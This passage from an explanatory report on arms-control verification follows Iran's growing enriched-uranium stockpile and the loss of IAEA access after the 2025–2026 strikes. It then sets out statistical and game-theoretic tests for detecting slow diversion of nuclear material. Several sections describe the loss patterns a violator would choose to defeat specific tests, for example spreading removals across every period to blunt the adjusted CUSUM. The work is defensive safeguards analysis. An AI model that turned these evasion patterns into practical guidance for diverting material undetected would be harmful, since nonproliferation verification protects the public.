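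Estimates of breakout time fell much faster than the stock grew. Independent experts put it at about three months in the spring of 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official as saying in March 2022 that it could be as little as a week. A Pentagon official told Congress in 2023 that it was about 12 days, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". By then, doubling the stock again could shorten the estimate by only a few days, but it could still add several bombs to what Iran might make in a month.

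Breakout time also leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon. American officials estimated in 2022 that this work would take Iran about a year, and the top American general said in 2023 that it would take several months. In an assessment published in 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a bomb. The Congressional Research Service adds that Washington had long expected Iran to use secret plants if it ever made weapons-grade uranium. The breakout estimates assume that Iran would use its declared plants, so they would not apply in that case.

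In January 2023 Iran took one significant step without telling the IAEA. It changed the arrangement of centrifuges at Fordow, where inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, according to FDD's *Exploiting America’s Declining Pressure* (2024). Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations. The agency had also spent years asking about four places where Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or equipment in the past. In May 2025 it assessed that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations at those sites but found no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy*.

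Other governments kept up sanctions, negotiated on and off to revive the deal, and passed resolutions of censure. Iran answered the resolutions with further steps. In June 2022, the month of one censure, it removed surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and has said it cannot reconstruct the record. After another censure in November 2024, Iran announced that it would feed uranium already enriched to 20 per cent into the centrifuges at Fordow. The agency expected this to raise output of 60 per cent material there from 4.7 to 37 kg a month. In line with that forecast, Iran's stock of 60 per cent material grew by about 41 kg a month between February and May 2025, or roughly one significant quantity every month.

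Inspectors could see all this but could not reverse much of it. Iran could dilute the uranium or ship it abroad and take the centrifuges apart, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running the newer machines. State Department officials acknowledged that even a full return to the 2015 limits would have left breakout time shorter than the original one year.

### Strikes, sanctions and the loss of access

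On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to open a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended on 24 June. From satellite images, the agency judged that the strikes had extensively damaged the plants at Natanz, and it expected very significant damage at Fordow. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in early July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

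Britain, France and Germany started a procedure, built into the 2015 arrangements, that would restore the old UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council voted 9 to 4 against keeping them lifted, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A second attempt, meant to allow more time for diplomacy, also failed, and the six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

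Iran and the agency signed a deal on new inspection arrangements in Cairo that month, but Iran cancelled it in November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 per cent uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By June the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile, according to the IAEA's report to member states, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Both the American intelligence chief and Iran's ambassador to the agency had said that spring that Iran was not enriching uranium.

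The formal response was slow even after the board had found a breach. The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report such a finding to the Security Council, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The board put this off at five meetings over the following year to give Iran time to change course. It finally voted to report in September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

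Little had changed by November 2026. Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Since June 2025 inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. They had never seen the plant at Isfahan, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the agency as admitting that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

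### Would a running total have helped?

Germany hid more than Russia or Iran did. The Allies did not know about the tractors or the full extent of the work in the Soviet Union, but they knew about the police, the paramilitaries and the general staff and chose not to press the matter. Russia hid the purpose of its tests, and the United States worked it out while the missile was still in development. Iran announced most of its steps in advance.

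Iran's openness makes it an odd example of salami tactics. It set deadlines and warned of further steps, whereas Maass would expect it to make each slice look like the last. It wanted the other parties to fear what was coming and offer relief from sanctions. The pressure did not bring relief, though Iran went six years without an attack on the scale of 2025. Maass's inequality allows for this. If retaliation means a war, the rival can lose more by retaliating than it expects to lose from the slices, even when that expected loss is large, so it may rationally and knowingly let a long series of them pass.

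A running total would have done little for the INF treaty. The permitted number of missiles was zero, so one was enough for a breach, and analysts had to interpret two kinds of test together rather than add up quantities. Germany's evasions could not be totalled either, because officers, aircraft factories and submarine frames have no common unit. A single list might still have made the pattern clearer, since Koch and colleagues observe that few people at the time saw the strategic purpose behind the separate evasions. But the control commission did produce such a list in December 1924, and the Allies closed the commission within a little over two years.

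Governments could read Iran's total every three months, but they had not agreed on what to do if it reached a particular figure. Suppose that in 2019 the remaining parties had agreed on a firm response if Iran accumulated one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The 60 per cent stock was at four-fifths of that level in February 2022 and growing, so the response would have been due within months. That was about three years before the bombing, when Iran had about a tenth as much of the material as it had by then. The parties might not have kept such a promise, since they included Russia and China.

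A count also needs continuous access, and in all three cases the inspection system shrank before the violator took its largest steps. The commissions left Germany in 1927, eight years before Hitler announced his army. INF inspections expired in 2001, well before Russia tested the 9M729. Iran cut back monitoring in 2021 and 2022, although inspectors kept visiting its declared enrichment plants until the strikes. A violator can also remove access in small steps. Each reduction looks procedural but leaves a gap in the record that later inspections may be unable to fill.

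### What the record leaves out

These cases cannot show how often small steps succeed. The record includes only violations that somebody discovered, and a series of well-hidden steps may leave no evidence. Historians know the details of German rearmament partly because Germany lost the next war. Their sources include the German navy's own account of its fight against Versailles, which prosecutors used at Nuremberg. A violator that kept its archives closed would look like a country that complied. The record also includes alleged violations that probably were not violations, such as the disputed Soviet nuclear tests.

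Koch and colleagues concede that their cases may be a skewed sample, because all of them involve non-compliance. They respond that hardly any arms-control agreement of the past century escaped violation. They mention New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, as a partial exception. The Obama administration regularly certified that Russia was complying with it. That exception has since weakened, because inspections stopped in March 2020 and, according to Schneider, the State Department disclosed in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's central limits more than once in the previous few years.

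The same history also supports a more favourable view of verification. Inspectors or intelligence agencies noticed the main violation in every case, usually while it was still small or unfinished. American officials challenged Russia over the 9M729 missile years before Russia fielded battalions equipped with it. Satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar during construction. The German army destroyed virtually all of its tanks and heavy guns under Allied supervision, and could not rearm on a large scale until the inspectors had left. The IAEA confirmed Iran's first breach within days and detected a few stray particles at Fordow. It had also verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of 60 per cent enriched uranium that it estimated Iran held when the war began. This record fits Baker's favourable verdict on nuclear verification.

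This view is persuasive for declared sites with inspectors present, where a state would have struggled to build up unnoticed. It applies much less to undeclared sites, and it defines success as detection. By Wolfsthal's standard, warning time exists so that governments can use it. The inspectors in Iran gave governments several years of warning, but for most of that time the governments did not agree on what to do.

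## Statistical tests for slow losses

Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium stockpile directly because Iran declared it. When a state secretly removes plutonium from a processing plant, inspectors have to infer the loss from the plant's accounts. They track the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the measured stock. If the state removes half a kilogram a month, the monthly MUF varies around half a kilogram instead of zero, and inspectors have to detect that shift.

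*Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* (Annibal, 1990) describes a "grey area" in which it is hard to decide whether a discrepancy comes from measurement error or diversion. Statistical tests that combine the results of many accounting periods can shrink that area without better instruments.

### How errors add up

Consider a single balance first, with a standard deviation of σ. An alarm at 1.65σ gives a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, and a loss then has to reach 3.3σ before the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. For 8 kg of plutonium, σ can be no more than about 2.4 kg. Large plants cannot achieve this over a year. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, take a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error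 of 0.3 per cent, or 24 kg. The smallest loss that a yearly balance would reliably reveal is 3.3 × 24, or about 79 kg, which is ten significant quantities. (The paper prints 92 kg, which does not match its own inputs.)

Monthly balances have smaller errors, but a slow violator takes less each month. Whether adding up the balances helps depends on how their errors are related.

Over 12 months, the total from a steady monthly loss grows twelvefold, while the standard deviation of the accumulated random errors in measuring inputs and outputs grows only about 3.5 times (√12).

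Errors in measuring the stock cancel almost completely, because January's closing stock is February's opening stock. If the operator measures it 1 kg too low, January's MUF is 1 kg too high and February's is 1 kg too low. In the running total, all the intermediate stocks drop out:

sum of MUFs = first opening stock + all inputs − all outputs − last closing stock

Systematic errors in measuring inputs and outputs grow twelvefold over 12 months, exactly as a steady loss does. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the general rule: the sum of *n* measurements has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of

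*n*σ_R² + *n*²σ_S²

where σ_R is the random error of one measurement and σ_S is the systematic error that they all share. For large enough *n*, the second term dominates.

Systematic error can quickly dominate the uncertainty in a sum of balances. Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, simulated a process with a stock of 1 unit and an input and output of 1 unit per period, each measured with random and systematic errors of 0.1. The standard deviation was 0.24 for one balance and 3.61 for the sum of 25. If the errors in different balances had been independent, the standard deviation of the sum would have been only 1.2. Systematic errors in the inputs and outputs account for about 96 per cent of the sum's variance.

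### A threshold on each period

To compare the tests, suppose the MUF has a random error of 1 unit per period, independent between periods, and no systematic error. A violator removes 0.5 units in each of 12 periods, or 6 units in all. The inspector will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

The simplest test compares each period's MUF with a fixed threshold. Engineers call this a Shewhart chart in factory quality control. If each test had a 5 per cent false-alarm probability, 12 tests would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, the inspector must limit the false-alarm probability of each test to 0.43 per cent, which puts the threshold at 2.63 units.

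The loss moves the average MUF from 0 to 0.5, so a random error of 2.13 units is now enough to cause an alarm. The chance of that is 1.7 per cent per period. Over the year, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − 0.017)¹² ≈ 18 per cent

The test is weak because it ignores all earlier periods. Twelve consecutive readings of 1 unit would not cause an alarm, although their sum would be about 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

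American regulators required a test of this kind in the early 1980s. Bowen (1982) compared it with alternatives for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Evaluation of Simultaneous Testing Procedures for Nuclear Materials Control and Accounting*. False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. Bowen simulated 500 plants with no loss over five periods and tested each period at the 5 per cent level, and 110 of the plants, or 22 per cent, had at least one false alarm.

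### A threshold on the running total

The inspector could instead add up all 12 MUFs and test the sum once, at the end of the year. The standard deviation of the sum is √12, or 3.46 units. For a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1.645 × 3.46, or 5.7 units. The violator has taken 6 units, slightly more than the threshold, so the detection probability is about 53 per cent. That is nearly three times the probability with separate tests, for the same data and the same false-alarm probability.

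A longer window raises the probability of detection further. With purely random error, it reaches 95 per cent after 44 periods, but by then the violator has taken 22 units.

Los Alamos Science (1980), the magazine of the American weapons laboratory, illustrated the difference with a simulated month at a reprocessing plant. The operator drew up a material balance every eight hours, and a violator removed the same small amount of material in each period from the 21st balance to the 63rd. Testing each balance separately produced no alarms, while testing the cumulative sum produced alarms almost as soon as the diversion began. This was a single run chosen as an illustration, so it does not establish a detection probability.

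The running total works best when the losses continue through the whole window. If the violator starts halfway through the year and takes 0.5 units in each of the last six periods, the first six add only error to the total, and the detection probability falls to 22 per cent. An inspector who knew the starting date could test the last six periods alone and raise the probability to 34 per cent.

A violator can also exploit a total that restarts every January. Burr and colleagues consider a loss equal to 3.3 standard deviations of the yearly balance. If the whole loss falls within one calendar year, the yearly test detects it 95 per cent of the time. If the violator spreads it evenly from July to the following June, each year's balance includes only half of the loss, and the chance of detection falls to 50 per cent in each year and 75 per cent over both.

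Testing the total every month instead of once a year would give earlier warning. It would also create more chances for a false alarm, so the inspector would have to raise the threshold and would miss more slow losses. The abstract of *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. Bonner and colleagues recall that in the 1980s some specialists expected monthly balances to detect slow losses better than yearly ones. A later proof showed that yearly balances do better when the violator spreads the loss in the way that is hardest to detect.

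### Page's CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published a test in 1954 that needs no fixed starting date. It keeps a sum that cannot fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

Here x(t) is the MUF in period t, divided by its standard deviation, and k is an allowance that the inspector subtracts each period. The inspector raises an alarm when S(t) > h.

If k = 0.25 and four successive readings are 0.9, −1.2, 1.4 and 0.6, the sum rises to 0.65 after the first reading. The second would take it to −0.8, so the inspector sets it to zero. The last two raise it to 1.15 and then 1.5. Because of the reset, the sum in effect starts from the most recent point at which the accounts showed no sign of a loss. Otherwise, several months of negative errors could push the sum far enough below zero to hide a later loss.

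Factories usually keep two such sums, one for upward and one for downward shifts, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains. An inspector looking for missing plutonium needs only the upward one.

Inspectors usually set k to half the loss per period that they most want to detect. With no loss, the sum tends to fall by k each period until it reaches zero, and with a loss of 2k per period, it tends to rise by k. A smaller k would let ordinary errors accumulate, and a larger one would cancel too much of the loss.

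The inspector then chooses h to control false alarms. A CUSUM runs indefinitely and will eventually give a false alarm at any plant, so statisticians describe it by the average time between false alarms. Burr and colleagues use about 20 years, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund relates these quantities. Let *d* be the average loss per period minus k, and let *b* = h + 1.166. The average number of periods before an alarm is then about

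(e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) / 2*d*²

or *b*² if *d* is zero. The table applies it to monthly balances with one false alarm every 240 months on average. Losses are in standard deviations of one balance.

| k | h | Average months to detect a loss of 0.5 a month | Average months to detect a loss of 2 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.92 | 21 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 23 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 36 | 2.6 |

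An inspector who sets k for large losses finds them a little sooner but takes much longer to find small ones. Even with the best k for a loss of 0.5, the violator has taken about 10 units on average when the alarm sounds.

In the 12-period example, k = 0.25 and h of about 4.7 give a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent over the year. By a similar approximation, the detection probability is about 45 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the running total. The running total does better here because the loss starts in the first period of the window, which is the best case for that test. The CUSUM trades some sensitivity in that case for better detection of losses that start at other times.

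*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) notes that the test gives the shortest expected detection delay in the worst case if the inspector knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change. Inspectors can study the distribution before the change at an honest plant, but they rarely know the one after it because the violator decides how much to take.

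Burr and colleagues found that a CUSUM with k = 0.5 detected the July-to-June loss 79 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the yearly test and 88 per cent for the two combined. When a loss of 1.65 standard deviations of the yearly balance all occurred in one period, the CUSUM detected it 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the yearly test. An earlier paper, *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013), compared yearly totals with more frequent tests over one and two years, and concluded that plants with frequent balances should use tests that run continuously.

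A moving 12-month total would have done even better, detecting the July-to-June loss 95 per cent of the time. But an inspector can't know in advance that a loss will last 12 months. Argentesi and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a length by testing every unbroken run of balances, which means 325 tests for 25 balances. A test of fixed length still seemed to do better when its length matched that of the loss.

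### The limit set by systematic error

Suppose the example also includes a systematic error, a faulty calibration that shifts every MUF by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. The standard deviation of a single balance rises only from 1 to 1.04 units. But the variance of the 12-period total becomes 12 + 144 × 0.09, or about 25, so its standard deviation rises from 3.46 to 5 units. The threshold has to rise to 8.2 units, and the chance of detecting the 6-unit loss falls from 53 to 33 per cent.

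Waiting longer no longer solves the problem.

| Periods in the running total | Detection probability, random error only | With a shared error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 53% | 33% |
| 24 | 79% | 39% |
| 60 | 99% | 45% |
| 120 | over 99.9% | 48% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 51% |

In a very long window the random error becomes negligible, and the inspector is comparing a loss of 0.5 per period with an unknown calibration error of about 0.3. The loss is 1.67 times the calibration error, barely above the 1.645 needed for an even chance of detection. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to be about 3.3 times the calibration error, or 1 unit per period. A violator who stays well below that rate can continue for years with little risk of detection by this test.

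Recalibrating instruments more often can make smaller losses detectable. Los Alamos Science described an idealised plant that processes 50 kg of nuclear material a day in 2 kg batches, with typical errors per batch of 2 per cent from random variation and 0.5 per cent from calibration. These figures give a standard deviation for a month's inputs minus outputs of about 10.7 kg if the operator calibrates monthly, and about 2.5 kg if the operator calibrates daily. The improvement depends on each calibration having an independent error. If technicians use the same inaccurate reference weight every morning, they introduce the same error each time.

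Statisticians have also tried to remove shared errors from the data. They use the earlier MUFs to predict the next one, subtract the prediction, and divide the remainder by its standard deviation. The adjusted values are independent, which makes thresholds easier to set. But a constant loss also makes the next MUF predictable, so the adjustment gradually removes it as if it were a calibration error. *On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy* (1987) analysed tests on such data and concluded that, even when the inspector knows the variance of the systematic error, a constant loss does not trigger an alarm any sooner, on average, than no loss.

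That result assumes that the systematic error never changes and that the loss was there from the start. If the plant first has a period without losses, the inspector can learn the calibration error from it, and a later loss shows up as a change. *A Statistic Sensitive to Deviations from the Zero-Loss Condition in a Sequence* simulated a reprocessing plant and found a fairly high chance of detecting both sudden and slow losses after such a period. An inspector therefore gains a lot from independently confirming that a plant's first few balances are free of hidden losses.

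### Simulations of trickle losses

Bowen's study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was an early attempt to compare four tests for what American regulators called "trickle" diversion. They were a test on each accounting period, a test on the running total, and two ways of testing both at once. Each simulation covered ten periods with the same loss in each. Bowen combined 24 sizes of loss with nine patterns of correlation between the periods' errors, and ran each of the 216 combinations 2,000 times.

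The best procedure depended on how errors were correlated from one period to the next. When errors were independent, the running total had a slight advantage for losses of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations per period. When an error in one period tended to reverse in the next, as errors in measuring the stock do, all three procedures that used the running total did considerably better than the separate tests. When errors tended to repeat, as systematic errors do, the separate tests were better at detecting small losses.

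However, the separate tests had the highest false-alarm rate in every case, so part of their advantage came from a lower effective threshold. In the example with five periods and no loss, they gave a false alarm in 22 per cent of the simulated plants, against 15 per cent for one of the combined tests.

Bowen thought that repeating errors were probably unrealistic, but had little evidence. The records of a working uranium plant over five periods were not detailed enough to settle the question. A rough calculation gave strong positive correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, which Bowen attributed to a flaw in the method. The correlations were between −0.4 and −0.2 under the assumption that only shared stocks linked successive periods, but this assumption leaves out shared instruments and staff.

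Bonner and colleagues used modern computers to make a broader comparison. They simulated 12 monthly balances at a generic reprocessing plant 100,000 times and applied 13 tests. The table shows the chance of detecting a steady loss of 0.3 standard deviations a month under three sets of measurement errors. "Adjusted" data are the MUFs minus the values predicted from earlier months. The last row gives the best possible result for an inspector who already knows the exact pattern of the loss.

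| Test | Errors mostly in the stock | Moderate shared errors | Large shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each month | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Running total | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| CUSUM on the original data | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| CUSUM on adjusted data | 71% | 9% | 7% |
| Best possible test | 82% | 15% | 11% |

In the first column, the choice of test makes a large difference. Adjusting the data removes much of the back-and-forth error from the stock measurements, and the CUSUM then comes close to the best possible result. In the other two columns, no test is much use, because even the best possible one detects only 11 to 15 per cent of such losses. A plant in that position needs to improve its calibration before looking for a better test.

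The running total does worse in the first column than the 12-period example suggests. One reason is that Bonner and colleagues tested it every month, which requires a higher threshold than a single test at the end of the year.

The timing of the loss changed the results as much as the errors did. In one simulation with large shared errors, the violator took nothing for five months and then 1 standard deviation a month for four months. The total was 4 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.6 in the steady loss. The CUSUM on adjusted data now detected the loss 83 per cent of the time, while the running total detected it 5 per cent of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate. The adjusted test did better because it could use the five months without losses to estimate the plant's shared error.

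All these probabilities assume that the inspector knows how large the measurement errors are, but in practice inspectors estimate them from limited data. Bonner and colleagues repeated the analysis of the four-month loss under the first set of errors, with an uncertainty of 30 per cent in the size of the random errors and 50 per cent in the size of the systematic ones. The running total's detection probability could then range from 11 to 92 per cent, while that of the CUSUM on adjusted data stayed between 96 and 100 per cent.

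## Tests the violator knows in advance

In the simulations described so far, researchers fixed the pattern of losses and then compared tests. A real violator would choose the pattern and might already know the tests from published papers. Game theory can handle this because it studies decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the use of game theory for inspections back to arms-control problems of the 1960s. They treat an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can influence the data.

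In the basic game, the violator wants to take a total amount *M* over *n* accounting periods and decides how much to take in each. The inspector chooses a test, subject to a limit on the false-alarm probability. Because the inspector does not know the violator's pattern, a cautious way to judge a test is by its guaranteed detection probability, which is the chance of an alarm against the pattern that the test is least likely to detect.

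### The test with the best guarantee

Much of the theory comes from Rudolf Avenhaus, of the German armed forces university in Munich, and several co-authors. Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, solved a version that allowed each side a limited set of strategies. In 1981 Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, gave the general solution for normally distributed errors. For a given false-alarm probability, the test with the best guarantee adds up the discrepancies over the whole window and compares the sum with a single threshold. It ignores every stocktaking between the first and the last. Its guaranteed detection probability is

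Φ(*M*/σ − *U*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the total, and *U* is the alarm cutoff in standard deviations (1.645 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent). Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. In the earlier example of 6 units taken over 12 periods, σ is 3.46, and the formula gives Φ(1.73 − 1.645), which is 53 per cent, as before.

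The violator's best pattern is to take, in period *i*,

*m*ᵢ = *M* × cov(MUFᵢ, total) / σ²

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly that period's error moves with the error of the total. If all the errors are independent and equally large, the violator takes the same amount every time. Otherwise the violator takes more in the periods with the worst measurements. If three independent periods have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, their variances are 1, 1 and 4, and a violator who wants 6 units takes 1, 1 and 4.

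The proof has one part for each side. In the first, the inspector tests the total. The total rises by *M* on average however the violator divides up *M*, so the chance of an alarm is the same for every pattern. The inspector can therefore guarantee the probability in the formula.

Suppose the violator uses the best pattern and the inspector finds out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test against a known pattern. With normal errors, that test is a weighted sum of the discrepancies, with weights that depend on the losses and the errors. The violator's best pattern makes all the weights equal, so the most powerful test is the plain total, and no test can beat the formula against this pattern.

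The inspector can guarantee at least that probability, and the violator can keep it from going higher, so neither side gains by changing its choice. The inspector loses nothing by publishing the test.

### What the guarantee costs

The running total is equally good against every pattern of loss, so it misses some losses that a simpler test would easily catch. The table compares it with a test that applies a threshold to each period, using the same 12 periods and a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent over the year.

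| How the violator takes 6 units | Threshold on each period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in each of 12 periods | 18% | 53% |
| 1 in each of 6 periods | 29% | 53% |
| 2 in each of 3 periods | 62% | 53% |
| 3 in each of 2 periods | 88% | 53% |
| 6 in one period | over 99.9% | 53% |

A violator who takes everything at once is almost certain to set off the per-period test, but has nearly an even chance of passing the running-total test, which adds the errors of eleven innocent readings to the one very suspicious reading. However, a violator who knows that the inspector uses the per-period test will choose the pattern in the first row, which that test is worst at detecting. The per-period test therefore guarantees only an 18 per cent chance of detection.

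The inspector can also run both tests, allowing each a false-alarm probability of 2.5 per cent. The running total's cutoff then rises to 1.96 standard deviations, and its worst-case probability of detection falls by 12 percentage points to 41 per cent. The pair still detects a single removal of 6 units more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The trade seems reasonable, since a violator who is in a hurry or does not know the theorem may remove everything at once.

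### Certainty against speed

The running total is tested at the end of the window, so a violator who takes 6 units in January has most of the year to use them before the test. The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt removal of separated plutonium within about a month, so it cannot rely on a yearly test alone.

The inspector could instead test the running total after every period. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985), a report from the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, West Germany, shows that the violator's best reply is to take nothing until the last period and then take the whole amount. The earlier tests then use up part of the permitted false-alarm probability with no chance of finding a loss. An inspector who cares only about the guarantee should therefore save the entire 5 per cent for the final test, which is again the Avenhaus and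 Jaech solution.

Suppose the inspector in the 12-period example tests every month, with the same false-alarm probability at each test and an overall false-alarm probability of 5 per cent for the year. The cutoff rises from 1.645 to about 2.3 standard deviations. If the violator takes 6 units in the first month, the alarm sounds that month more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the violator waits until the last month, the detection probability is about 30 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a single test at the end.

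Adding an early test lowers the chance of detecting a loss by less when the periods share errors. In the Karlsruhe report's example, a large plant has two balances, and a single final test would detect the loss 95 per cent of the time. Adding a test after the first balance reduces this to 93 per cent at worst. The same calibration errors affect both balances, so the two tests partly repeat each other and the extra one causes few additional false alarms.

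### A game in which the violator can stop

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, made early detection valuable in the game itself and let the violator change plans halfway. Their game has two periods:

1. The violator, who wants 1 unit in all, takes an amount *m* between 0 and 1.
2. Both sides see the first discrepancy. The inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or lets it continue.
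3. The violator takes the remaining 1 − *m* or stops.
4. Both sides see the second discrepancy, and the inspector decides whether to raise an alarm.

In the version they solved, the violator gains 1 from an undetected diversion of the full unit, and the inspector loses 1. If there is an alarm, the violator loses *b* and the inspector loses *a*, whether or not the alarm is justified. If the inspector lets the first period pass, it also loses *d* × *m*, because the material taken early has gone undetected for longer.

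They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone. When *d* is zero and the two periods have equal errors, the inspector never raises an alarm in the first period and tests the sum of the two discrepancies in the second. The violator, if it cheats at all, takes half in each period. The running total is therefore still the best test even when the inspector is free to act earlier, as long as time has no value.

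When time matters, the inspector starts raising alarms in the first period, and the violator takes less in that period. The table shows three of the solutions. In each, an alarm lowers the violator's payoff by 2 and the inspector's by 0.8, and each period's error is as large as the total amount the violator wants.

| Cost of delay, *d* | Amount taken in first period | First-period alarm threshold | False-alarm probability | Detection probability |
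|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 8% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 9% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 11% | 40% |

Both sides change their behaviour a good deal, but the chance of detection stays almost the same because the violator responds to the stricter early test by postponing more of the diversion. The inspector benefits somewhat, since less material is missing in the meantime, but gets slightly more false alarms.

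Whenever the inspector lets the game continue, the violator continues too, even though it has the option to stop. If a high first discrepancy were sure to make the violator stop, the inspector would know that nothing more would disappear, so it would have no reason to wait for the second period and would raise any alarm immediately. Avenhaus and Zamir solved only the case in which the violator either complies or follows one fixed plan. They conjectured that the equilibrium always has this form and expected similar results for more than two periods, but proved neither.

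In this game, heavier penalties make cheating less likely but can make undetected violations more likely. With *d* at 0.05, raising the violator's penalty for an alarm from 0.4 to 6 reduces the probability of cheating from 87 to 41 per cent. The detection probability also falls, from 86 to 16 per cent, because even a small risk of a severe penalty makes the violator hesitate, so the inspector can relax the test to avoid false alarms. The chance that a violation occurs and goes undetected therefore rises at first, from 12 per cent to a peak of 38 per cent.

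These high rates of cheating arise because neither side commits first. If the inspector were sure of compliance, every alarm would be false, so it would stop raising alarms, and the violator could then cheat safely. The inspector can prevent this by announcing its test and binding itself to use it. In the game with a penalty of 2 and *d* at 0.05, the violator cheats 61 per cent of the time and the inspector's expected loss is 0.60. With a binding announcement of the same test, the violator complies and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 0.06, all of it from false alarms.

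The violator is indifferent between cheating and complying at that point, so Avenhaus and Zamir suggest making the thresholds slightly stricter. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to inspections over time and again found that the inspected party complies under reasonable assumptions. One assumption that matters a great deal in practice is that the violator believes an alarm will have serious consequences, which Germany in the 1920s had good reason to doubt.

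### Six tests on a model plant

The Karlsruhe report also compared six tests on a model of a very large reprocessing plant, which handles 1,000 tonnes of fuel and about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The operator draws up a balance every five working days, and the window covers 60 balances, or a year and a half of operation. The standard deviation of one balance is 4 kg. If nobody recalibrates the instruments, the standard deviation of the total is 154 kg.

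Avenhaus and colleagues simulated several patterns of loss and set the false-alarm probability at 5 per cent over the whole window. "Adjusted" tests again use each discrepancy minus the value predicted from earlier ones. The power-one test compares the running sum of adjusted discrepancies with a threshold that rises over time. The first row gives the best possible result for an inspector who knows the loss pattern.

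| Test | 50 kg over periods 11–50 | 50 kg in two bursts of six periods | 50 kg over all 60 periods | 500 kg over all 60 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test for the known pattern | 99.9% | 99.9% | 9% | 94% |
| Running total, tested every period | 7% | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| CUSUM on original data | 9% | 9% | 9% | 94% |
| Threshold on each adjusted discrepancy | 25% | 99.6% | 5% | 22% |
| CUSUM on adjusted data | 96% | 99.9% | 5% | 26% |
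| Power-one test | 89% | 98% | 5% | 50% |

No test is best in every column. As in the earlier simulations, the adjusted CUSUM is excellent when some periods are free of losses. A violator who knows this will take material in every period. Doing so slows the violator only from 1.25 to 0.83 kg per period, but it cuts the probability of detecting a 50 kg loss from 96 to 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm probability.

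The timing of the alarms shows the same weakness. When the loss came in bursts, the adjusted CUSUM raised the alarm within about five periods of the start, on average. When a steady loss ran from the first period to the fortieth, the alarm came in about the fiftieth, on average, because the test treated the loss as a calibration error until the loss stopped.

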